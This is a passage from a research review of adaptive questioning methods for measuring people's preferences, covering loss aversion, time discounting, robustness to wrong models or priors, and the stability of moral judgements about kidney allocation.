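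v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and −λ(−x)^ρ for losses

The parameter λ is the weight on losses. People with a λ above 1 are loss averse, and people with a λ below 1 are *loss tolerant*. The parameter ρ describes their attitude to risk in gambles with no possible losses. People with a ρ below 1 prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. A third parameter measures consistency, as β does in the discounting model.

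One of the questions offers a choice between $0 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of winning $10 and losing $12. A person should accept the gamble if λ is below (10/12)^ρ, which is 0.83 if ρ is 1 and 0.88 if ρ is 0.7. Accepting therefore suggests loss tolerance, but the exact cutoff depends on ρ, so DOSE also has to ask about gambles without losses to estimate ρ.

The polling company YouGov put the questions to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in 2015, and 1,465 of them answered again about six months later. One module of ten questions covered risk and losses, and another covered time preferences. Participants' choices affected their earnings, which averaged $9. With ten questions and two possible answers to each, there are only 1,023 points at which the computer has to pick a question. Researchers can therefore calculate the whole tree in advance, and the survey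 website only needs to look up the next question. A tree for 20 questions would have over a million such points.

Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE's accuracy in two ways. They first used data from 120 students in earlier laboratory experiments, who had all answered the same 140 questions, and let DOSE choose the order. After 20 questions, its estimates were on average 12% away from those based on all 140, compared with 21–22% for a random order. A random order took about 45 questions to match DOSE's 20-question accuracy on loss aversion and 55 to match it on risk aversion. The researchers estimated the parameters in the same way for both orders, so this reduction of somewhat more than half came from how DOSE chose the questions.

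The second test compared DOSE with two standard methods on 10,000 simulated people. In a *price list*, a person chooses repeatedly between the same gamble and rising sums of money. In a *lottery menu*, a person picks one of six gambles.

| Method | Average error, loss aversion | Correlation with true value | Average error, risk aversion | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 0.86 | 21% | 0.66 |
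| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 0.91 | 15% | 0.79 |
| Two price lists | 36% | 0.65 | 37% | 0.45 |
| Lottery menu | not measured | not measured | 35% | 0.28 |

The claim that DOSE is about twice as accurate as standard methods comes from a simulation. The simulated people chose according to the formulas that DOSE assumes, which favors DOSE. DOSE also had a much longer test, with 20 questions compared with the single decision in a lottery menu.

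With the real respondents, it was at least possible to check whether the estimates were stable over time. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations over six months of 0.38 for loss aversion, 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.45 for time discounting. Price lists and another common measure of risk aversion had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.33 for the same people. DOSE is clearly better, but 0.41 is still low for describing an individual. Of the people DOSE classified as loss tolerant in the first survey, 71% were classified the same way in the second. Guessing would have been right around 50% of the time, since about half of the population is loss tolerant.

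The reduction in noise affected what the researchers could find. In the 2015 survey, people with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse, with a standardised coefficient of −0.21 when Chapman and colleagues measured risk aversion with DOSE, but only −0.04 when they used a price list. The price list also showed the relationship when they kept only the respondents who made relatively consistent choices. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a paper on the method, includes this among its main results.

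### Half the population is loss tolerant

The finding that 53% of Americans were loss tolerant drew the most attention. Textbook accounts treat loss aversion as nearly universal, and in eleven earlier studies, mostly of students, only a third of participants were loss tolerant on average.

Chapman and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2020 with 1,000 new respondents and a longer, 20-question module. This time 57% were loss tolerant, compared with 32% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh who took a very similar survey. The raw choices also show the difference, as 60% of the public and 28% of the students accepted the gamble on winning $10 or losing $12. A group of 87 experts had predicted 31% for students, which was almost right, and 30% for the public. Chapman and colleagues also cite another team's estimate that 43% of a representative sample was loss tolerant.

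Adaptive questioning wasn't essential to this discovery, since price lists in the same survey gave similar shares. It mattered more that the survey reached people outside universities and offered them gambles that lose money on average. An earlier survey of the general population had asked about 56 gambles, none with a negative average payoff, so it had little chance of detecting loss tolerance. An adaptive algorithm would have had the same problem if its permitted questions had excluded such gambles.

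The measured share of loss-tolerant people also depends on the length of the module. A ten-question version in the 2020 survey put it at 47% instead of 57%. Chapman and colleagues suggest the prior as an explanation. Its average λ was 2.3, so a mildly loss-tolerant person has to answer several questions before her estimate falls below 1. The shorter module also used a slightly different mix of questions.

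### Sorting people among theories

DOSE and the discounting experiments assume a theory and estimate its parameters. In *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019) instead tried to find out which of six theories each person follows. One was *expected value*, under which people choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Two were versions of *prospect theory*, which adds loss aversion and distorted probabilities. The others were a standard model of risk aversion and two models in which people care about the spread and skew of the payoffs.

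BROAD pairs each theory with every series of answers, mistakes included, that a follower of that theory might give. It draws an imaginary line between every two of these possibilities that belong to different theories. Instead of maximizing information gain, it picks the question expected to cut the most lines, giving more weight to lines between likelier possibilities. A question that would reveal only which mistakes a person makes cuts no lines.

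Ray (2015), in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, compared the rule with others on simulated people who answered wrongly 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. The rule identified the right theory in significantly fewer questions than information gain, which could do poorly when people made errors. The best rule depends on the goal, because a question can reveal a lot about a person's parameters without helping to decide which theory is right.

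In the experiment with people, 57 participants from two Californian universities made 30 choices between gambles for real money. BROAD could classify most of them with confidence, most often under prospect theory, followed by expected value. Ray and colleagues also looked for signs of strategic answers and found none. But the participants answered only questions chosen by BROAD, so the experiment can't show how many choices a good fixed list would have needed. The confidence of the classifications also depends on which theories are included, because someone who follows a rule outside the six tested would still be assigned to one of them.

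ADO can also compare formulas for how people discount future rewards. Cavagnaro's *On the functional form of temporal discounting* used it this way, first testing it against several non-adaptive designs in simulation and then running it in an experiment with people. Chapman and colleagues report that the experiment took 80 questions, which is too many for most public surveys. Ahn and colleagues needed 10 to 20 questions to estimate the discount rate k within a single formula.

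### How strong the baselines were

ADO may look efficient because it is compared with the staircase and the random order, which are both fairly weak baselines. Some simple adaptive procedures need fewer questions than ADO.

*Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* describes a version, used in Japan, of a procedure that measures the discount rate k with five choices. A person first chooses between 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in three weeks. If she chooses to wait, the next delay is longer, such as two years, and if she takes the money now, it is shorter, such as one day. After five choices, the procedure has found the delay D at which the later reward loses half its value. Under the hyperbolic formula, this happens when kD = 1, so k is 1/D. The procedure needs no prior and doesn't have to search for the most informative question.

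Five choices with two answers each can distinguish only 32 values of k. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that the corresponding delays in the original version run from one hour to 25 years. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 1.5 times the one before, and the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.11 in log k. That is as small as ADO's posterior spread for the students after 42 choices. But this calculation assumes error-free answers, and the five-question procedure, unlike ADO, can't recover from an early mistake. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a more efficient task than the five-question procedure, but they did not include it in their experiments, and they note that no one had rigorously tested its reliability.

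*A computer adaptive measure of delay discounting* describes another method based on a form of binary search. Its developers built the method from the answers of 4,190 people. Procedures like these would be a harder test for ADO than the staircase.

A good fixed design would be another useful baseline for judging adaptive methods. Valentin and colleagues studied people who repeatedly choose between options with unknown chances of a reward, as with slot machines. The researchers calculated the most informative reward probabilities in advance and kept them fixed. In an online experiment, these designs identified the model that best described each person more efficiently than the designs researchers normally use. Some of the benefit credited to adaptive methods may therefore come from calculating which questions are informative, which researchers can also do for a fixed questionnaire.

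The latest large comparison of methods does not settle this for real people. Kerrigan and colleagues include delay discounting among their test problems, with a choice between a sum today and $100 later, but they generate the answers with the hyperbolic formula instead of collecting them from people.

The number of questions also doesn't show how long each one takes. Ahn and colleagues warn that a run of difficult choices may tire or frustrate people. For consistent participants, ADO narrowed its search within 10 choices and would then have kept asking nearly the same question, so the researchers mixed in easy ones. *Active Inference with People* (2026) offers a more systematic rule that weighs the expected information from a question against drawbacks such as its expected response time.

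### A narrow posterior can be wrong

Precision, reliability and validity are separate properties. A measurement is precise if the posterior is narrow, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. It is valid if it captures the trait the researcher cares about, which should show in behaviour outside the test.

The width of the posterior shows how precisely the parameters are known only if the choice model and the prior are right. Ahn and colleagues ran into this problem when they capped k at 0.1 for their first 15 patients and some patients' estimates reached the cap. Someone with a k of 0.3 values $800 in 30 days at $80 today, but under the cap the model could not estimate a value below $200. Her posterior would pile up just below 0.1 and look very narrow. A second session would give the same result, making the estimate seem highly reliable. The researchers raised the cap to 1 for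 the remaining 20 patients, and none of their estimates reached it. They report that leaving out the affected patients made little difference to the overall results.

A wrong formula can be harder to notice than a limit on k, because estimates collect at the limit. Ray also used BROAD to compare five theories of time preference with 40 students, and found very limited evidence for the hyperbolic formula that the discounting experiments assume. Most students' choices fitted a more flexible version with an extra parameter. The sample is small, but the result suggests that even a very precise estimate of k may describe a curve that doesn't quite match how the person discounts.

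In the discounting experiments, students' ADO and staircase estimates had correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. Ahn and colleagues attributed the disagreement to noise, mostly in the staircase. But given each method's same-day test-retest reliability, noise alone should have left correlations of about 0.93 on the first visit and 0.96 on the second. The two methods may have measured slightly different things. They use different delays, and if the hyperbola fits some delays better than others, the best-fitting k will depend on which delays are used.

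Reliability depends on who is in the sample. The online workers' estimates were about three times less precise than the students', yet just as reliable. Reliability compares noise with the differences between people, which are larger in a diverse group. For example, if log k has a standard deviation of 2 across people, an error of 0.339 still gives a reliability of 0.97. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error gives 0.69. A survey about a value that most people share could therefore have low reliability even if it measured everyone well.

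### More questions, less validity

In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022) tested whether extra questions help predict behaviour. They used an adaptive task with 20 choices about money and time, estimated each person's time preferences after every question, and checked how well each set of estimates predicted behaviour outside the task.

Among 1,308 people, predictions of their choices in a different money task were best after seven to nine questions, depending on the parameter, and then got worse. The long-term discount factor predicted an index of everyday behaviours, such as flossing and smoking, about as well after six questions as after 20. In a second group, predictions of credit scores, which were available for 417 people, stopped improving after seven questions.

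Li and colleagues think that people gradually develop shortcuts that suit the test but not the rest of their lives. In another of their experiments, participants had to move the mouse over a box to see each amount or delay. They opened 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the 32nd, and increasingly compared one feature across the two options instead of weighing each option as a whole. People also made less patient choices when the delays appeared in hours than when the same delays appeared in days.

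The researchers accept that the adaptive task may have contributed to the decline, because its questions get progressively harder. But when they reanalysed a fixed survey in which 70 people chose between laptops, they found a similar peak after three or six questions.

The findings support using adaptive questions, which gather most of their information before people settle into shortcuts. They also show the risk of judging a method by its posterior, which would normally keep narrowing between the seventh question and the twentieth while the predictions stayed the same or got worse. Reliability may even rise as people settle on a rule and apply it consistently. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, both methods were more reliable on the second visit, which the researchers attribute to practice.

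In the DOSE surveys, loss aversion and risk aversion were about equally stable but differed in what they predicted. Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant people were more likely to gamble, kept more of their assets in stocks and had suffered more financial shocks. Their measures of risk aversion, including the one from DOSE, mostly showed no relationship with these behaviours. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that measurement error may explain why studies of risk aversion and behaviour get mixed results. It may be part of the reason, but reducing the error with DOSE didn't make risk aversion a good predictor.

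*Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse* used both the 27-item questionnaire and an adaptive task with patients, to make the measurement more reliable. Discounting was related to depression but didn't predict who would relapse after stopping antidepressants.

### From one or two parameters to many

Even when a model has only two or three parameters, adaptive methods estimate some better than others. In the discounting experiments, estimates of the consistency parameter β were much less reliable than those of k, and Ahn and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation. In the DOSE simulations, estimates from the same ten questions correlated with the true values at 0.86 for loss aversion but only 0.66 for risk aversion. An algorithm with a fixed number of questions has to divide them between the parameters.

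Questions about money are also unusually easy to adjust. A computer can change an offer by a few dollars or a delay by a few days, and nearly every such choice gives some information about k. A dilemma about fairness is much harder to change in small, meaningful steps, and the answer may depend on several values at once. Researchers who study patience can also check their estimates against credit scores or savings. There is usually no comparable record of behaviour for the weight someone gives to fairness between transplant patients, so a survey could be precise and reliable without anyone being able to tell whether it was valid.

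## Analyses and simulations with a wrong model or a wrong prior

An adaptive method uses its model of the respondent both to interpret each answer and to choose the next question, so a mistake in the model can make both worse. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulations, in which researchers know the respondent's real preferences.

### One slip in the discounting example

In the earlier example with three possible discount rates, taking $50 now over $100 in 30 days lowered the probability of the middle rate, 0.01, to 0.5%. Suppose 0.01 is the respondent's true rate. She would normally wait for the $100, but she misreads the screen and takes the $50.

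A simple precaution is to assume that some answers are random. If 5% of answers are coin tosses, the chance that she takes the $50 becomes 0.95p + 0.025, where p is the chance under the original model.

| | No allowance for slips | 5% of answers assumed random |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information from the question | 0.88 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Probability of 0.001 after the slip | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Probability of 0.01 (the true rate) | 0.5% | 2.9% |
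| Probability of 0.1 | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Uncertainty that remains | 0.04 bits | 0.35 bits |

The computer still assigns the true rate a low probability, but it now has about eight times as much uncertainty left, so a procedure that stops when its estimate is precise enough is more likely to continue. However, the expected information from the question is about a sixth lower, and the computer will need more answers even from someone who never makes a mistake.

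With only three possible rates, one more good question can undo most of the slip's effect. If the computer repeats the offer and she waits this time, the probability of the true rate climbs back to 40% without the allowance and 34% with it. Real procedures consider many more rates, and then the misread answer also leads to a poor next question. Suppose the computer had also considered a fourth rate, 0.2. Without the allowance, 0.1 and 0.2 share nearly all the probability after the slip, so the computer tries to tell them apart. A shorter delay does this best, such as $50 now or $100 in 7 days. She values that $100 at $93 and correctly waits, but someone with a rate of 0.1 would probably wait too. Her correct answer therefore raises the probability of the wrong rate, 0.1, from 50% to 84%, and that of her true rate only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

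### Active learning bias

Further answers can't fix a model that has the wrong form, though enough of them will eventually outweigh a slip. Suppose a person rates how much a patient's time on a waiting list should count, and her rating is the square of the number of years. She gives a five-year wait 25 points and a ten-year wait 100. The researcher assumes the ratings follow a straight line. The most informative questions for estimating a line are at the two ends of the range, zero and ten years, and the line through those answers gives a five-year wait 50 points, twice her real rating. If the questions were spread evenly over the range, the best line would give it 33. Averaged over all waiting times, the squared error is six times as large with the endpoint questions, and asking them again wouldn't reduce it. The line also fits both answers perfectly, so the researcher couldn't detect the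 error from the data.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem in Bayesian adaptive design. *Active learning bias* occurs when a model fitted to adaptively chosen questions predicts worse, over the whole range of situations that matter, than the same model would with its best parameter values. They measure it as:

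ALB = (error of the adaptive estimate / error of the best-fitting version) − 1

The error is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true answers, so confident wrong predictions cost the most.

They ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model allowed for the curve, it learned faster from adaptive questions than from random ones, and ended up equally accurate with either. The same was true when the model had an unnecessary cubic term, so the extra flexibility caused no bias. When the model assumed a straight line, its final error was larger with adaptive questions than with random ones.

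The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, which the researchers measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the true distribution of answers to the one predicted by the best version of the model. In this type of regression, the choice of questions depends on the model and the prior but not on the answers, so the same lopsided set of questions caused more bias when the model was more wrong.

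The bias disappeared when the researchers raised the assumed standard deviation of the answers from 100 to 1,000. It fell by almost as much when they gave the model that assumed more noise the questions chosen for the one that assumed less. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from interpreting the answers more loosely, because a model with vaguer predictions is less wrong by their measure. This protection is limited, since in the waiting-list example a line through the two ends still gives a five-year wait 50 points however much noise the model assumes, although with more noise the model is no longer very confident in that estimate.

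They then simulated choices between gambles and a payoff of zero. Each of 200 gambles offered a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss of L dollars. The model had a single unknown, α, which describes how strongly the value of money depends on the amount:

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

The simulated people instead followed prospect theory, so they gave losses up to twice the weight of gains and distorted the probabilities. After 100 choices, adaptive questions led to worse predictions of their behaviour across the 200 gambles than random questions did. The assumed formula cannot represent loss aversion. For example, a loss-averse person may turn down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, but the formula gives that gamble a positive value for any α above zero. The formula makes her refusal most likely when α is close to zero, so the computer would mistake her dislike of losses for indifference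 to the size of the payoff.

More misspecification generally led to more bias in this task too, though the relationship was weaker. Assuming noisier choices again reduced the bias. In a further simulation with yes-or-no answers, extra noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

These results concern what happens after many answers, whereas most of the surveys described so far stop after 10 to 40. The results also depend on which situations matter, and in the gambling task all 200 gambles mattered equally. Someone eliciting values for an AI system would first have to decide which choices the system is likely to face, because a set of questions that represents one use may not represent another.

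### A wrong prior

In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman and colleagues considered a milder mistake, in which the model is right but the prior doesn't match the participants. They call this *prior misinformation*. It could easily arise if, for example, a researcher based the prior on students and then surveyed the general public.

The first simulation was of an exam with 31 levels of difficulty. The prior was centred on average ability, while the candidates' abilities were centred well above or below it. ADO estimated ability better than a fixed exam that used each level once. Even with a wrong prior, ADO ended up more accurate than the fixed exam with the right one. The second simulation was of a memory test with 100 trials to estimate how fast a person forgets. ADO again did better than a fixed design with the same prior, for every prior tested. But a fixed design with the right prior generally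 did better than ADO with some of the wrong priors.

In the exam simulation, broad priors recovered faster because unexpected answers shifted them more easily. Answers from low-ability candidates moved the posterior more than expected, but the estimates didn't approach the truth any faster because many of those answers were guesses.

The results were different when the aim was to choose between theories. Another simulation used ADO to test whether people forget along a power curve or an exponential curve. The priors looked neutral but didn't match the simulated population. At first, the evidence favoured the wrong curve, and it did so more strongly with ADO than with the fixed design.

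The two goals differ in how the prior enters the calculation. When the goal is to estimate a parameter, each possible value makes its own fixed predictions. The prior only sets the starting probabilities, which further answers can outweigh. A theory with unknown parameters makes no definite prediction until someone averages over their possible values:

p(y | x, m) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | m)

Here m is the theory, and p(θ | m) is the prior over its parameters. If that prior is wrong, the theory appears to predict something that it doesn't.

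Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a person discounts money hyperbolically or exponentially, where exponential discounting means that value falls as e^(−kD) over a delay of D days. The prior puts k close to 0.01 for hyperbolic discounters and close to 0.05 for exponential ones. This person is a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.1. Offered $50 now or $100 in 30 days, she takes the $50. The researcher expected a hyperbolic discounter to make that choice 0.5% of the time and an exponential one 99.6% of the time, so her answer favours the wrong theory by more than 200 to 1. ADO selects questions on which the theories' predictions differ most, and here the difference comes from the mistaken prior. More answers would eventually correct the error if the prior left some room for a k of 0.1, but a short experiment might end before then.

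Sloman and colleagues point out that the same problem arises whenever the researcher wants to learn only some of the parameters. For instance, a researcher who wants to learn only the weight on fairness still has to average over the other weights and the respondent's consistency.

One solution is to learn the parameters before comparing the theories. Cavagnaro's experiment on theories of discounting used three quarters of its 80 questions for this. The researchers had hoped that a single score for learning the theory and its parameters together would be more efficient, but it brought no consistent improvement. They also recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand with several different populations to check that it can still identify the right theory, which takes computing time but no extra questions.

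### Choosing questions that limit the error

Researchers have since proposed several ways to make adaptive design more robust. They have tested Gaussian-process models on people, but have used only simulations to test generalised Bayesian design, maximin design and criteria based on more than information gain.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by splitting the error into three parts. The truth is f*, the best version of the wrong model is f̄, and the version learned from the answers is f̂:

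E(f̂ − f*)² = E(f̄ − f*)² + E(f̂ − f̄)² + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

For a five-year wait in the rating example, the true value is 25, the best line gives 33.3 and the learned line gives 50. The learned line's squared error is 625, of which 69 comes from the model's form, 278 from poor estimation, and 278 from both errors going in the same direction. Asking about a five-year wait would be *de-amplifying*, because it would pull the estimate back where the two errors add up.

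Their method, R-IDeA, multiplies three scores for each question. The first is the usual expected information gain. The second is higher for questions that make the whole set more representative of the situations that matter, and a setting λ controls how much this counts. The third is higher for questions where the current estimate is far from f̄. Since f̄ is unknown, the method trains a substitute that fits the answers so far but differs from the current estimate by at least τ.

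Tang and colleagues justify the third score with a proof that the errors add up when f̂ and f̄ are far enough apart, but the proof ignores the direction of the errors. If the truth is 0, the best version gives 1 and the estimate is −10, the distance is large but the errors partly cancel. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs.

In three simulations with wrong models, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error, ahead of random questions, ordinary information gain and a version without the third score. The tasks were fitting a line to a curve, locating sources of sound and timing blood samples to track a drug. In the last two, R-IDeA chose the least representative questions of all the methods, so representativeness can't explain its success there. The method needs a known range of target situations and good values for λ and τ, and the researchers have no automatic way to set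 these. Changing one setting affects the other properties.

### Giving each answer less weight

In *generalised Bayesian design*, the computer changes both how it reads the answers and how it picks the questions. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the usual update with:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss)

The loss measures how badly a parameter value fits the answer, and ω, the learning rate, sets how much the answer counts. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer and ω is 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem. With a smaller ω, the formula raises each answer's probability to the power ω. In the three-rate example, the slip leaves the true rate with a probability of 3.8% if ω is 0.6 and 23% if ω is 0.2. The discount applies to both good and bad answers, so with an ω of 0.6, ten answers count for about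 as much as six normally would.

For numerical measurements, the researchers prefer a loss that gives less weight to results far from the prediction without discounting ordinary data. The loss requires a smooth formula for the probability of a result, so they couldn't use it for choices between two options.

The computer selects questions by maximising the *Gibbs expected information gain*. As in ADO, this is an average of how far each possible answer would move the beliefs. But it weights the answers with the same loss function instead of their predicted probabilities, so answers that look like contamination have less influence on the choice of question.

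Barlas and colleagues simulated four problems, each with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong kind of noise. In the problem closest to value elicitation, the computer had ten questions, each offering a pair of baskets, to learn a simulated shopper's preferences. With an ω of 0.6, the error was low in all three conditions. In a drug-monitoring task with an ω of 0.2, the new method learned more slowly than standard design when the model was correct, but often did best when it was wrong. Standard design performed well when the noise differed only slightly from what the model assumed, as in a task about locating objects. In the drug task with a wrong model, simply raising probabilities to a power gave predictions that got worse as data accumulated.

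The learning rate ω is hard to set in advance because a poor prior requires a high ω, so that the answers can correct it quickly, while a poor model requires a low one. A researcher who is unsure of both has no obvious choice, and the method doesn't set ω automatically.

Barlas and colleagues also tested R-IDeA. In the drug task with a wrong model, its error was so much higher than that of the other methods that they left it off the graph. Two of the three researchers had helped develop R-IDeA, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the result. R-IDeA is meant for a model that gets the overall relationship wrong, but these tests involved outliers and a wrong noise model.

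### Preparing for the worst case

The method in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) also requires choosing how much to trust the model. It treats the experiment as a game in which the experimenter chooses questions and an opponent then changes how the answers arise to make them as uninformative as possible. The opponent has to stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model, because otherwise it could make every answer useless. The experimenter picks the questions that would reveal the most in this worst case.

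The solution has one setting, α, between 0 and 1, which stands for trust in the model. The best way to update beliefs is to raise the probability of each answer to the power α, so the game leads to the same discounting rule as generalised Bayesian design with ω equal to α. The rule for choosing questions is different. When α is close to 1, it is approximately:

expected information gain − ((1 − α) / 2) × variance of the information gain

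The second term penalises questions whose usefulness varies a lot. If α is 1, the rule is ordinary information gain, and as α approaches 0 the experimenter learns nothing.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. The first was a regression task in which the actual noise had more extreme values than the model assumed. The second was an A/B test, in which the experimenter splits people between two versions of something and counts the successes. These counts varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the typical error of the estimates.

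| Trust in the model (α) | Regression, random design | Regression, optimised | A/B test, random design | A/B test, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

In the regression, nearly all of the improvement came from optimising the design, and trusting the model less then lowered the error by only 4%. In the A/B test, the robust method cut the error by a third, but trusting the model too little raised it again. The standard method was also badly overconfident in both tasks. Its credible intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, and lowering α improved this.

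Abdulsamad and colleagues also compared their criterion with the Gibbs information gain on an A/B test with 100 people. With α at 0.147, their method had a slightly lower average error, 0.071 compared with 0.076. However, it achieved this by assigning all 100 people to one version and collecting no data on the other, whereas the Gibbs information gain split them 39 to 61. This might be acceptable in a product test, but in a survey of values, a similar design could leave out one of the values and rely on the researcher's prior for it.

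### Models that assume less

Improving the model may be better than distrusting it. For example, the logistic formula for noise assumes that people answer most reliably when one option is much better than the other. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) use a formula in which answers are unreliable both when the options are nearly identical and when they are so different that people struggle to compare them. If they are right, a question that should be easy according to the logistic formula may be hard for the person. They tried the method on artificial preferences, sets of text summaries and a simulated robot.

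A *Gaussian process* goes further and uses no formula for preferences. It estimates the chance that a person will choose to wait, given any combination of immediate sum and delay, rather than estimating a discount rate. It assumes that similar questions get similar answers. The computer then asks about offers for which the answer is still uncertain. Researchers can add artificial answers at the start for questions where the choice is obvious, such as $790 now or $800 in ten years.

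Chang, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Modeling Delay Discounting using Gaussian Process with Active Learning*. Thirty students at Ohio State University completed the new Gaussian process procedure and ADO with the hyperbolic formula, twice each. Because the Gaussian process assumes less than the hyperbolic formula, its estimates took longer to settle (about 30 choices, compared with about 20 for ADO) and were less repeatable on average (a mean squared difference of 0.047 between the two rounds, compared with 0.026).

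But the averages don't show that some students' ADO results changed a lot between rounds. All of these students had much more consistent results under the Gaussian process, and their choices tended to follow curves that a hyperbola fits poorly. This is probably the best evidence from real people in this area that a wrong model can make a consistent person look erratic.

Chang and colleagues also used each fitted model to predict the answers to the other method's questions. ADO's model was right 49.99% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the Gaussian process was right 56.53% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models predicted answers to different questions, and both methods are designed to pick questions whose answers are hard to predict. Even so, ADO's accuracy is poor for a model that gives such precise estimates of k.

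Some people's choices broke rules that nearly every discounting formula assumes, such as the rule that someone who accepts a sum now will also accept a larger sum now. Chang, Pitt and Myung, in *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior*, identified two such patterns that recurred in their data. Pitt (2021), in *Robust Autonomous Adaptive Experimentation*, gives the example of a person who was inconsistent when the options were extreme. A Gaussian process can map such a pattern but can't show what caused it. The person may have an unusual preference or may just have stopped paying attention to questions that seemed silly.

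A flexible model is also more likely to mistake noise for a preference. In one simulated run with 10% noise, the Gaussian process came close to the true curve within 20 questions, and then its error began to rise. But with enough data, a flexible model can keep improving after a simple one has reached its limit. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a computer learned a person's preferences about a robot's behaviour. With the same adaptive method, a weighted sum of features stopped improving before its error fell below 10%, while a Gaussian process continued to learn. Adaptive questions also took 545 fewer comparisons than random ones, which would save a person about 18 hours at two minutes per comparison.

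A survey cannot ask anyone nearly that many questions. The discounting task was manageable because its questions vary in only two ways, the sum and the delay. Questions that compare two transplant systems with six outcomes each vary in twelve ways, so few of them are similar and each answer reveals less about the rest. Smoothness is itself an assumption, and it fits poorly if a person's judgements change abruptly at a threshold, as they do for some of the simulated moral judges that Keswani and colleagues used.

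## Repeated surveys and simulations of moral judgement

Simulations can show what happens when respondents are inconsistent, but not how inconsistent real people are. For moral questions, the best evidence of that comes from studies that asked the same people the same questions more than once.

### The same kidney question, up to 20 times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited people online and showed them 60 pairs of hypothetical patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. For each pair, participants chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. None of the questions were adaptive.

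The researchers ran a small study, with 19 people in the final analysis, and a larger one with 52, in which each repeated pair appeared twice per session. In one easy repeated pair, one patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain five years and had none. People gave the same answer to pairs like this at least 99% of the time. In a harder pair, one patient would gain ten years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while the other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three.

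On the three hard pairs in the larger study, people departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time. In the small study, they did so 10% of the time on the one pair that really divided participants. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. This measure overstates people's consistency, because someone who answers at random still matches her usual choice half the time. For the hard pair above, the average and the spread across people imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

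Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the hard pair above, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all her answers and used them to score every patient, rather than asking how hard each choice felt. The best predictor of an unstable answer was a small gap between the two patients' scores. On the hard pairs, the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43.

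This is a problem for adaptive methods, which concentrate their questions on near-ties as their estimates narrow. If a person departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, one answer gives at most 0.42 bits of information about that choice, compared with 0.92 bits if she departs from it 1% of the time. The logistic formula already allows for such errors, but it treats them as independent, so that further questions will average them out. If a person's weights vary from day to day, her answers in one session are all shifted in the same direction, and more questions in that session only measure that day's weights more precisely.

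### Changing weights or noisy answers

To find out whether the weights themselves changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to just 60 answers. When the researchers simulated a respondent who always followed the same rule, models fitted to the simulated answers agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

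They took the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated respondent never made a mistake. A person with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes would also produce models that agree less than 88.6% of the time, so we can't tell from the gap whether people changed how they decide or just answered inconsistently.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate the two. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, again with 60 kidney comparisons in each. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out sooner. People changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

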